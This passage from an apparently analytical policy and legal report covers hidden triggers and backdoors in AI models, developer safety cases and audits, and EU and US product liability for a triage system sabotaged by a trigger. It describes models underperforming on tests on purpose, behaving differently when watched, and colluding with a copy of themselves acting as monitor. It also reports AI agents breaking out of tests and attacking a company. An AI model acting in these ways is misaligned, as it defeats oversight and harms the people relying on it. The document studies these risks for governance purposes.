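| EU Code of Practice | Tests that limit deception, and checks of training data for tampering | The developer, evaluators it appoints and the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Published risk framework, including risks from internal use | No required auditor; the attorney general can sue |
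| RAISE Act | Published safety protocols | A new state office, from 2027 |
| Federal access before release | Not public | The federal government |

None of these rules requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden trigger. The Code has the most relevant requirements, and the Commission has the strongest powers to check what developers tell it.

### What companies offer as evidence

A company that says its model is not secretly misaligned, or that nobody has sabotaged it, is making an absence claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different mixes of evidence to address these risks.

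The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against a model that works against its operators. It says that a model that can plan harm without writing anything revealing may need further safeguards, which researchers are still developing. An assessor can therefore ask how much the model can do without written reasoning, since the safeguard weakens as that ability grows. Google's accidental penalty on a Gemini model's reasoning also showed that training can make shortcuts harder to see.

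The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several claims that could support a finding that safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. The claims are that the model cannot cause the harm by itself, that it reliably follows human values and instructions, or that the system around it can detect and restrict what it does. A hidden trigger directly undermines the claim about values and instructions, but the others could still hold. An assessor should ask which claims OpenAI relies on for a particular model. After the July break-in, the claim that the surrounding system will restrict the model also needs more support than a description of that system's design.

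Anthropic published a full argument in October 2025, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the models it then had in use, mainly Claude Opus 4. The company wrote it as practice for later obligations under its own safety policy. Simplified, the argument has three parts:

1. Tests and audits had found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals.
2. The model wasn't good at carrying out long, complicated plans in secret, partly because it did much of its difficult reasoning in writing.
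3. Monitoring and security inside the company made it harder for sabotage to go unnoticed.

Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model's own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR, which reviewed the report externally, agreed with the overall risk assessment but had reservations about parts of the argument.

The report doesn't need to claim that the model has no hidden goals, so it is easier to defend than a clean test record presented as proof of safety. Clean behavioural tests are weak evidence against a rare trigger, since they probably wouldn't have set it off. Evidence that the model lacks an ability is stronger, because a trigger can't make a model do something it has no ability to do. That evidence holds only if the tests measured the model's real ability, and a model could deliberately underperform on them.

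The second part also becomes less convincing with each generation of models. Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more without written reasoning, so Anthropic can't simply reuse an argument it made for Claude Opus 4. A newer report has to rely more on monitoring or on evidence from the model's internal activity.

Outsiders have disputed that evidence too, including cheema, who objected that Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2 gave little indication of how the model's awareness of being tested had changed its choices. Without that information, an assessor can't tell how far to discount the model's good behaviour in the audit. Anthropic could provide it by running the same tests with the internal signs of awareness suppressed, then reporting what changed and how completely the suppression worked.

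If an employee plants a backdoor, the model may have no goals of its own for an audit to find, so the evidence has to come from training records instead. A risk report that covers only what a model might choose to do can be entirely true and still omit this kind of sabotage.

### How a safety case handles a trigger

Anthropic's pilot report has the basic structure of a safety case. A safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, such as "this model will not cause a major cyberattack when customers use it through our service". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why together they are enough to support the original claim. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step.

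A reviewer can test a safety case against hidden triggers by assuming that one exists and working out which steps fail. Suppose a developer relies on the model's own good behaviour, a second AI that monitors it, and a human who approves risky actions. If each of these three barriers fails in 10% of dangerous situations and the failures are independent, all three fail in one dangerous situation in 1,000.

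Now suppose the monitor is a copy of the same model, and the trigger that corrupts the model also stops the monitor from flagging it. Those two barriers fail together, and the combined failure rate rises to one in 100. If the trigger also makes the model describe its action so persuasively that the human always approves it, the rate rises to one in ten. The safety case would then understate the risk by a factor of 100, even if the evidence for each barrier were accurate.

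Containment-based arguments, which rely on restrictions and outside monitoring rather than on the model's good intentions, need the same check.

Regulators could ask for this exercise without requiring new tests. The EU Code already requires developers to describe when their reasoning would stop holding. An undiscovered trigger in the model is a foreseeable condition after so many published experiments. If the developer's whole argument fails under that condition, the AI Office should treat the argument as an absence claim, whatever the developer calls it.

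A safety case can also make weak evidence look organised. The developer chooses the claim, the evidence and often the reviewer, and a long document with many cross-references can make it hard to notice that a central step is a guess. The reviewer therefore needs enough access to rerun the most important tests and enough independence to publish any disagreement.

### Levels of audit assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much an outside audit can establish. The levels range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that can withstand deception. The paper was published at the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits.

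The Decoder reports that Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4, the top level, is meant to provide "treaty-grade" assurance, which suggests evidence strong enough for governments that don't trust each other. Auditors would have to keep checking as the company changed its models and reach conclusions that held up even if someone tried to mislead them, which would take far more than a longer red-teaming exercise.

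These demands address weaknesses in the evidence on hidden triggers. A developer could show auditors one model and release another, alter its training log, or leave an unfavourable test out of the file. Auditors could detect a swapped model by taking their own fingerprint of the deployed weights, and an altered log by comparing it with independent records, such as computer usage. Continuous checks would catch undisclosed fine-tuning after the audit.

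The EU Code's outside evaluations seem closer to Level 1, since developers choose the evaluators and give them access for a limited time. The Commission's powers could support a much deeper investigation, with employee-level access and no logging by the developer. But these investigations would be occasional rather than continuous, and the Commission would have to repeat them for each important change to the model.

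Even a perfect Level 4 audit couldn't prove that a model has no hidden trigger, because an honest developer's complete records may not reveal poisoned text or an accidental trigger. An audit that resists deception protects auditors from being misled by a dishonest company, and perhaps by a model that behaves differently when watched, but it doesn't give them a way to find every condition that changes a model's behaviour.

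A high rating would still help the call company. If auditors had verified the base model's data sources, training log and released weights, the company could replace several entries on its list of missing records with evidence. The rating would cover only the version the auditors examined, so the company would still have to test whatever its own fine-tuning added.

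## EU product liability for a defect no test revealed

In March 2028, a man having a stroke calls 112 because his arm is numb and his speech keeps slurring. Something in the transcript matches a hidden trigger, and the call software ranks his case as minor. The company's separate rule for callers who are "not breathing" doesn't apply to him, and he dies before an ambulance arrives.

His family can claim compensation under national laws based on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). They have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. If they succeed, the company can avoid liability only by proving an exemption in Article 11. The most important here is the development-risk defence, which covers defects that science could not have discovered.

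### Which national laws are ready

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date by one day, because products launched on 9 December would otherwise have fallen under neither the old directive nor the new one. In this example, the company first sold its software in February 2027, so the new directive applies, and Article 4 lists software as a product. If sales had begun in November 2026, the family would have had to use the law based on the 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

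A directive obliges governments to pass laws, but doesn't by itself let a family sue a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from about August 2026, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws, twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany passed its act on 8 October. Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill by 4 December.

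In a country that is late in transposing the directive, the family would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The family might also have a claim against the state for the delay. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that even in Germany, courts still have to work out when a software error gives rise to a claim.

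### Who the family can sue

The call company is the manufacturer because it developed the software and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for any defective component it built into the software, so it can't defeat the claim by blaming the downloaded model. It can't use a contract to limit its liability to the family.

The company might argue that it only modified somebody else's product. A person who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. A workshop that replaced a machine's motor, for example, could use this defence if the brakes were defective. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the company would struggle to identify an unaffected part. It would have a better argument if it had used an adapter, which leaves the original weights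 unchanged, but it would still be selling the whole system as its own product.

The family can also sue the original developer if its weights made the software defective, unless the directive's exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity applies. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which help courts interpret it, putting software in an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market unless that happens in the course of a commercial activity.

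A university that shares a model for research would probably be exempt. A firm that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service is a harder case. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. A model may not fit that description if its developer publishes only the weights or restricts their use.

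If the developer is exempt, the call company alone owes the compensation. Otherwise, the family can claim the full amount from either firm, and the firms can dispute their shares afterwards. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the call company's design or instructions caused the defect. Running the fatal call through both the downloaded model and the finished version would provide good evidence of the cause. If only the finished version fails, the fine-tuning is the likelier cause.

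### Whether the software was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large is entitled to expect, not at what a particular buyer or caller expected.

The company would reply that nobody expects perfect triage, since experienced call-takers also miss strokes, and that 10,000 clean test calls suggest the software rarely makes dangerous errors. That reply is reasonable if the claim concerns an ambiguous call, but weak if the software would have ranked the same symptoms correctly with a different district name in the transcript, because the public may expect symptoms to determine the ranking.

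Article 7 also helps the family if the product's purpose is to prevent harm, because a court must then consider whether it failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm does not sound in a fire. The company could argue that its software only sorts a queue, but emergency centres buy it so that urgent patients get help sooner.

A warning wouldn't free the company from liability, because the recitals rule out avoiding it "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". The warning "We cannot rule out a hidden trigger" is honest and belongs in the sales documents, but it doesn't make the software safe enough for a man having a stroke.

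Once somebody proves the trigger in one case, later claimants should find it easier to prove a defect. In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015), the manufacturer had found a possible fault in certain groups of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a judge could treat every device in such a group as defective because patients depended on them so heavily, even though nobody had shown that the particular devices in the case were faulty. The new recitals allow a similar inference for products in the same series as one already proven defective.

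Copies of software are more alike than pacemakers. Every centre running version 2 has the same weights, so a trigger proven at one centre exists at all of them. The comparison fails when nobody has found a trigger, because the pacemaker claims rested on the manufacturer's own findings about those devices, whereas general research shows only that some models can contain triggers. If that were enough, every language model would be defective. The comparison is also weak for two products built on the same base model, because different fine-tuning can leave a trigger working in one and almost inactive in the other.

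### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The family may start with only a transcript and the ranking, but a transcript that mentions a numb arm and slurred speech, together with a ranking of "minor", should meet that standard.

The family should ask for the logs of that night, the exact version in use, the fine-tuning data, and all the test results, including unfavourable ones. The most informative step would be for an expert to run the same transcript through the stored version again, then change one detail at a time. If the call jumps to the top of the queue when the district name changes, the family has found the trigger.

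Article 9 doesn't mention rerunning a model. The recitals extend disclosure to documents a defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. That would cover a table of past rankings by district but probably not fresh experiments. A judge could treat the stored model itself as evidence and let a court-appointed expert run it on the company's premises, which would also protect trade secrets.

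Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts should refuse non-specific searches. Hidden triggers make it difficult to be specific, because a family that doesn't know the trigger can't name the document that would reveal it. Starting with the stored version and the centre's own records would keep the first request narrow. If the rerun pointed to a transcript format, the family could then ask for the training calls in that format.

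German business groups object to the disclosure rules. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), from the national chambers of commerce, argues that they contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and force companies into elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. The industry federation BDI (2026) wants courts to read the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly. Their concern is fair where a competitor could learn something from the file. It has less weight here, because only the company can replay the fatal call, and courts can restrict who sees the documents and attends the hearings.

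The original developer's records are harder to obtain. Defendants have to disclose only evidence they hold, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The family may therefore have to sue the developer just to get the training log. If the developer is exempt as an open-source supplier, that may not be possible.

### What a court may presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the family but lets courts fill some gaps with presumptions, which the company can rebut.

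| What the family shows | What the court presumes | How this works for the stroke call |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | A defect | Useful if the company holds back the stored version, but not if it never kept one |
| The software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Depends on whether the AI Act's requirements already applied |
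| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | Arguable if the transcript was clear |
| The software was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A delayed ambulance is the typical result of a wrong ranking |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Probably the family's best route |

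The liability rules already apply in March 2028, but if the company hasn't changed the software's design since launch, the family can't invoke the presumption for broken safety rules by citing a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The company launched the software in February 2027, before those requirements applied. If they did apply, a company that took no measures against data or model poisoning would seem to breach them.

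Another weakness is that a court can presume a defect when a company withholds a log, but not on that ground when the log never existed, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. The recitals partly close this gap by treating the absence of legally required logging as a breach of safety rules. Until a logging requirement applies, a company with thin records may be better off in court than one with complete records.

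The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Ranking a stroke below a sprained ankle comes close if the transcript made the symptoms clear. If the man had said only that he felt "a bit odd", the company could call the ranking an understandable error.

That leaves excessive difficulty. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove, but the family still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or weaker national rules.

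Causation could be hard to decide even after the trigger is found. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with this kind of stroke die when an ambulance comes promptly, and 60 die when it comes late. The delay then accounts for 30 of the 60 deaths, or half. The directive doesn't set a percentage for "likely", so two national courts could disagree about the same figures. The presumption for typical harm may decide the case, because under it the company would have to prove that the man would have died anyway.

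### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defectiveness to come to light. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, Hofmann and Pflücke, 2025) calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. The 1985 directive contained nearly the same defence, so judgments under it are still useful.

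The company would argue that "defectiveness" here means the specific trigger in its model's weights. It tested 10,000 calls, scanned the model and tried 500 district names, and none of this exposed the trigger. The company would say that knowing other models have contained triggers does not mean this one could be discovered.

The family would describe the defect more broadly. Research on hidden triggers had been public since *Sleeper Agents* appeared three years before the launch, and the company knew that it couldn't see how the base model had been trained. The family would argue that the company chose to sell the software anyway, so it should pay when the known danger occurred.

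The 1997 judgment in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95) helps the family on what counts as knowledge. British law allowed the defence if a producer of similar products couldn't have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission objected that this made the test depend on how a reasonable producer behaves. The Court dismissed the case because the Commission hadn't shown that British judges would misapply the law. But it held that the relevant standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice.

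Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which a European producer couldn't realistically be expected to know. The research on hidden triggers is in English and free to read online. The call company can't defend itself by saying it missed the papers or that no competitor looked for triggers. It probably can't rely on the cost of testing either, because if replaying four million calls would have exposed the trigger, somebody could have discovered it.

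But the Court was judging the wording of a statute, not a case about a defective product, so it didn't decide how closely the available knowledge must match the defect. Its standard also works best for knowledge that spreads by publication. The person who planted a trigger knows what it is, and the original developer may have unpublished test results, but neither seems accessible to the call company.

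#### Infected blood and exploding bottles

The English High Court came closest to the family's argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Transfusions had infected 114 claimants with hepatitis C. The blood services knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for at least part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. He rejected the defence because it protects producers only from unknown risks. A producer that knows of a risk supplies the product at its own risk, even if it can't tell which units are defective.

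An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient had received blood from a donor whose HIV infection was too recent for the available test to detect. The court considered the blood defective but accepted the defence. The risk was known in that case too, so the two courts disagreed about whether the defence applies when a risk is known but no test can detect the defect. The stroke case depends on that question.

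The comparison with hepatitis helps the family less if the trigger was planted. Blood services had seen patients fall ill and could estimate how often it happened, but nobody can make such an estimate for planted triggers. Accidental triggers are a closer match, because researchers have found them in released models. Later English judges have criticised Burton's view that a court should ignore whether a defect was avoidable when it decides what the public may expect. Their criticism concerned defectiveness, so the call company could use it to argue that its software wasn't defective in the first place.

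In another respect, the family's case is stronger than the blood claimants' was, because the call company could have chosen a base model with published training data or sold simpler software, whereas patients would have died if the blood services had stopped giving transfusions.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly in 1995, in a case about a reusable mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack and injured a child. The bottler's inspections matched the latest technology, but the court held that the defence does not cover manufacturing defects, where one item departs from a sound design. The risk of such bottles exploding was well known, so the difficulty of finding the cracked one did not excuse the bottler.

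A cracked bottle is one faulty item among thousands of good ones, whereas a hidden trigger is in every copy of the software. The company would therefore call the trigger a design defect, for which German law still allows the defence. The family could answer that nobody designed the software to rank strokes as minor. They would argue that the intended design was sound and one training run went wrong, so the model as a whole is the single faulty item, like the cracked bottle, however many copies exist. This argument is convincing for poisoned data or an altered file, but less so for an accidental trigger, which may follow directly from the company's deliberate training choices.

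#### How broadly to describe the defect

The family's argument risks abolishing the defence for software. It is common knowledge that programs contain bugs. If that counted as knowledge of the defect, no software company could rely on Article 11(1)(e). The legislators would then have included software in the directive while removing one of its defences without saying so.

A sensible limit would be to ask whether published knowledge was specific enough to act on. A company can't act on the general knowledge that software has bugs. The research on hidden triggers is more useful because it identifies where they come from, which suppliers' records matter, and which independent safeguards would limit the harm. It is closer to the hepatitis warning than to the general knowledge about bugs, although it falls some way short of that warning because it lacks a rate of occurrence.

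| Trigger | If this trigger had to be discoverable | If knowledge of the class is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A district name | The defence probably fails, because a search of 500 names had a good chance of finding it | It fails |
| A transcript layout that the company's own data tied to bad rankings | It probably fails, because the company could have compared results by format | It fails |
| A theme combined with a date | It may succeed | It probably fails |
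| A backdoor with a cryptographic lock | It succeeds if the company can prove that it was this kind | It fails, because researchers had published the method |

The broad reading fits the purpose of no-fault liability better, because the company chose the model and can insure against the loss, while the man on the phone could do neither. But the wording also allows the narrow reading, and the Court of Justice hasn't decided which one applies to a defect like this. On either reading, the company should expect to lose if an ordinary targeted search would have found the trigger.

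A family may also avoid the dispute by arguing that the defect was the lack of a separate rule for obvious stroke symptoms, rather than the trigger. Anyone could have discovered that gap in February 2027 by reading the company's rule, which dealt only with breathing. The company could reply that a later, better product doesn't make the earlier one defective, but stroke symptoms were already known at the time.

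### A backdoor with a proof that nobody could find it

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a certain kind of backdoor is undetectable. A defendant whose product contained one would have a mathematical argument, which no blood service or bottler ever had, that better testing of the finished product would have been useless.

On the narrow reading, a backdoor that has been proved undetectable is the ideal case for the defence. On the broad reading, the same proof defeats the defence, because its publication gave every buyer of a pre-trained model notice that such backdoors were possible. The courts would have to decide whether the defence protects only companies that could not have known of the risk, or also those that knew of it but could not detect the defect. The English and German judgments support the first answer, and the Amsterdam judgment supports the second.

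The company must show that this particular trigger was undetectable, which would be hard in practice. The theorem doesn't cover pre-trained language models, and an inspector might have noticed a lock like the one Draguns and colleagues built. Without a confession or the attacker's key, the company may be unable to show whether its trigger was detectable. A scanner's failure to find the trigger afterwards would not prove that it was undetectable.

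The defect might also have been detectable earlier, even if it was undetectable in the finished model. If the attacker tampered with the random numbers used in training, the developer might have prevented this by generating them with a method outsiders could check. The call company would say it had no access to the training. The family would answer that Article 11 concerns the state of scientific knowledge, not what one company could see after choosing a supplier that kept no records.

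That answer is persuasive but incomplete. If the original developer planted the backdoor and falsified its log, no check available to the call company would have helped. The defence seems deserved only in this situation, but this is also when the family most needs somebody to be liable, because the guilty developer may be abroad, insolvent or exempt.

### Countries that remove the defence

Article 18 lets countries make companies liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. A country can keep an existing rule of this kind if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new rule must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate, and the country must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

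Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. The arguments about blood and bottles would therefore be irrelevant if the man had died in Finland, but might decide the case if he had died in Germany.

A government could use Article 18 to remove the defence for software that ranks emergency calls. Insurers would then have to price a risk whose frequency is unknown, and small suppliers might leave the market. But the category is narrow and the buyers are mostly public services. If the defence stays, bereaved families bear the loss from a risk they didn't know they were exposed to.

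### Updates, sabotage and the ten-year limit

A manufacturer that can still supply updates, directly or through somebody else, remains in control of its product under Article 4. This greatly affects the call company's defence, which under the recitals depends on scientific knowledge throughout the period of control, not just on the day of sale. Suppose the company sells its software in February 2027, and in January 2028 somebody publishes a scanner that would have found the trigger. If the company can still update the software in March 2028, it can no longer say that the trigger was impossible to discover with existing scientific knowledge.

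Article 11(1)(e) is less clear than the recital. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control, and a defendant could claim that it may choose either. That reading would make the words about control almost pointless, because a company would always choose the earlier date, when less was known.

A separate exemption for defects that arose after the sale also depends on control. The company can't use it if the defect was within its control and came from its own update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the software safe. Under the recitals, a repair is beyond the company's control if an emergency centre refuses to install it. That refusal may excuse the company for the missing update, but not for the trigger, which was in the software when it was sold.

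These rules could give a company a reason to stop updating its product, since Article 7 takes into account when a product left the manufacturer's control. That would be bad for emergency software, and buyers can prevent it by requiring updates in their contracts.

Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce the company's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If an attacker had slipped the trigger phrase into the call record, the company would have to pay in full, though it could try to recover the money from the attacker. The family would still have to prove that the vulnerability made the software less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

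The company's liability ends ten years after the product reached the market, unless the family has already started proceedings. A separate three-year limit begins only when the family knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company, so a hidden defect can delay its start but does not extend the ten-year limit.

Article 17 extends the ten years to 25 if a personal injury emerged too slowly for an earlier claim. The extension is for illnesses with slow-emerging symptoms, such as some cancers caused by exposure to a product. A hidden trigger is a latent defect, but the injury it causes may be immediate. If a date trigger in software sold in February 2027 kills somebody in March 2037, the family's right to compensation will have expired before the death.

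A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and the recitals include modifications made by updates or continuous learning. But the directive relies first on product safety law to define "substantial". Under the AI Act's definition, retraining that the company planned in its initial assessment may not qualify. The company could then retrain its software every month for eleven years, and the original ten-year period would still expire.

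### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for lost or corrupted data. The family can recover financial losses such as funeral costs. National law decides whether relatives can claim in their own right and whether they receive anything for grief. There is no cap on the total.

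Companies and public bodies can't recover their own losses under the directive, so the emergency centre can't claim the cost of replacing the software or rechecking a year of calls. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for work and damage to data used even partly for work.

Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves justify a claim under the directive. If a trigger pushed every caller from one district down the queue for a year, and all of them recovered, none could use the directive to claim for the unequal treatment. They would need discrimination law or another national remedy.

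### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed another directive to help people who sue over harm from AI under national fault rules. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The argument resumed after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam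 Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has likewise said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's political group, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

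The AI Act can prevent harm and punish companies, but its fines don't compensate anyone. The 2024 directive gives Kokalari's side a better argument. It already gives the stroke victim's family court-ordered disclosure and presumptions, and it doesn't require them to prove fault. The withdrawn proposal would have added little for them, and a second set of rules might have given the lawyers more to dispute.

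The gap is much clearer for Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. It isn't a natural person, its losses were commercial, and the agents may not have been a product on the market at the time. Hugging Face would have to rely on national law, which may require it to prove that OpenAI was at fault. A new act limited to harm that businesses suffer during testing would fill that gap without changing the rules for the family, but its drafters would have to decide whether a developer must pay even when it took every known precaution.

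## Liability in the United States and proposals for reform

Suppose the man with the numb arm and slurred speech had called 911 in an American city, and the same trigger had made the system rank his case as minor. His family would sue under state law, because the United States has no general federal product liability statute. City emergency centres often have some legal immunity, so the main defendant would be the call company.

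Many state courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding, and some states still follow its 1965 predecessor. The 1998 version recognises three kinds of defect.

| Defect | What the family must prove | Can the company's care defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departed from its intended design | No |
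| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | Often |
| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product was not reasonably safe without it | Often |

Only a manufacturing defect makes the company liable however careful it was, so the family would prefer to put the trigger in that category.

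### Which kind of defect a trigger is

A court would first have to decide what a trained model's intended design is. A better reading is that it consists of the data, the training method and the files the company meant to use. If it were instead the behaviour the company wanted, every wrong ranking and every software bug would be a manufacturing defect, and almost nothing would count as a design defect.

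On that reading, a planted trigger is a manufacturing defect, because somebody made the product depart from the recipe by adding poisoned examples or editing the weights. If a saboteur poisons a vat of soup, every can filled from it is defective, so the company could not rebut the claim just by objecting again that every copy is identical. The argument is weaker if the original developer planted the trigger on purpose, because the call company then used the file it meant to use. The family would have to argue that the company intended to use a model without sabotage.

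An accidental trigger results from the training recipe, so it fits the category of design defects. The family needs to propose an alternative design. The most convincing one is a separate rule that sends any call mentioning slurred speech straight to a dispatcher. This rule is inexpensive and also catches ordinary errors, so the family doesn't have to prove how common triggers are. Proposing a different base model would be harder, because an expert would have to show that it had no similar fault.

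Some states offer an easier route. In California, a family can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* apply this test to ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A caller would probably expect the same symptoms to get the same rank in every district.

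A model that recognises tests is the worst fit, because nobody tampered with it and the remedy may be a better test rather than a different product. A failure-to-warn claim works best here if the company knew its test results might not carry over to real calls. The family would have to show that the emergency centre would have acted differently if warned, for instance by keeping human call-takers in charge of the ranking. If the company didn't know about the problem, the family would have to argue that it tested carelessly.

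### A defect inferred from the failure

A plaintiff may never find the trigger, but Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability lets a jury infer a defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and other causes don't fully explain it. The usual example is a new car whose brakes fail on an ordinary road.

The company would answer that even sound triage software makes occasional mistakes, but its own test record weakens that answer. If it insists that sound software almost never ranks a clear stroke as minor, then this ranking suggests that the software was unsound. Replaying the call, as in the EU case, could also show whether the ranking depends on the district name, which ordinary error wouldn't explain.

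### Unknowable risks, later warnings and deadlines

Two New Jersey decisions illustrate the dispute over liability for risks that nobody knew about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that science had not yet revealed the danger when they sold their products without warnings. The state's supreme court did not allow this defence, reasoning that companies can spread the cost of injuries through their prices and that liability for unknown dangers encourages them to invest in safety research.

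Two years later the same court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. In *Feldman v. Lederle*, an antibiotic had discoloured a child's teeth, and the court held that a company must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. But the court held the company to an expert's knowledge of the field and made it prove that the information had been unavailable. The Restatement and most states are closer to *Feldman*.

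Under *Beshada*, the call company would be liable for failing to warn about a trigger that no test could have found. Under *Feldman*, it could argue that nobody knew of this trigger, but experts knew by February 2027 that downloaded models could contain one. That general knowledge is enough to write a useful warning or a backup rule, since neither requires knowing the trigger phrase. How narrowly a court describes the defect therefore matters less here than under the EU's development-risk defence.

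Duties can also arise after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
- The danger justifies the cost of the warning.

The call company has a list of its customers and meets these conditions as soon as it learns of a trigger. An open-weight developer may not know who downloaded its model. Under section 11, neither has to recall a product unless the government orders it, but a company that recalls one voluntarily must do so with reasonable care.

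Deadlines for suing vary by state. California generally gives a bereaved family two years, but the period may start later if the family had no reason to suspect wrongdoing. California has no general cut-off measured from the date of sale, whereas Indiana bars most product claims ten years after delivery to the first user. The death in March 2037 that came too late for a claim under the EU directive could still support a claim in California, but probably not in Indiana.

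### Whether AI software is a product

All three defect categories apply only to products, which the Restatement defines as tangible property or anything distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. If the call software is a service, the family must prove negligence and has no strict liability claim, even if the trigger was planted.

Courts have long distinguished a tool from the ideas it conveys. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The same court suggested in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

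The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long exchanges with chatbot characters. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as extending to AI a design-centred approach that courts had used for social media.

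The judge also let the mother pursue Google as a component supplier, because she alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped to integrate it. Publishing similar technology would not have been enough. An open-weight developer goes further by supplying the actual weights, but it may not have helped build the call software.

*Garcia* is weak authority because the judge had no evidence to weigh and assumed the mother's allegations were true. She refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the parties later agreed to settle. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

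The decisions of 2026 have not settled the question:

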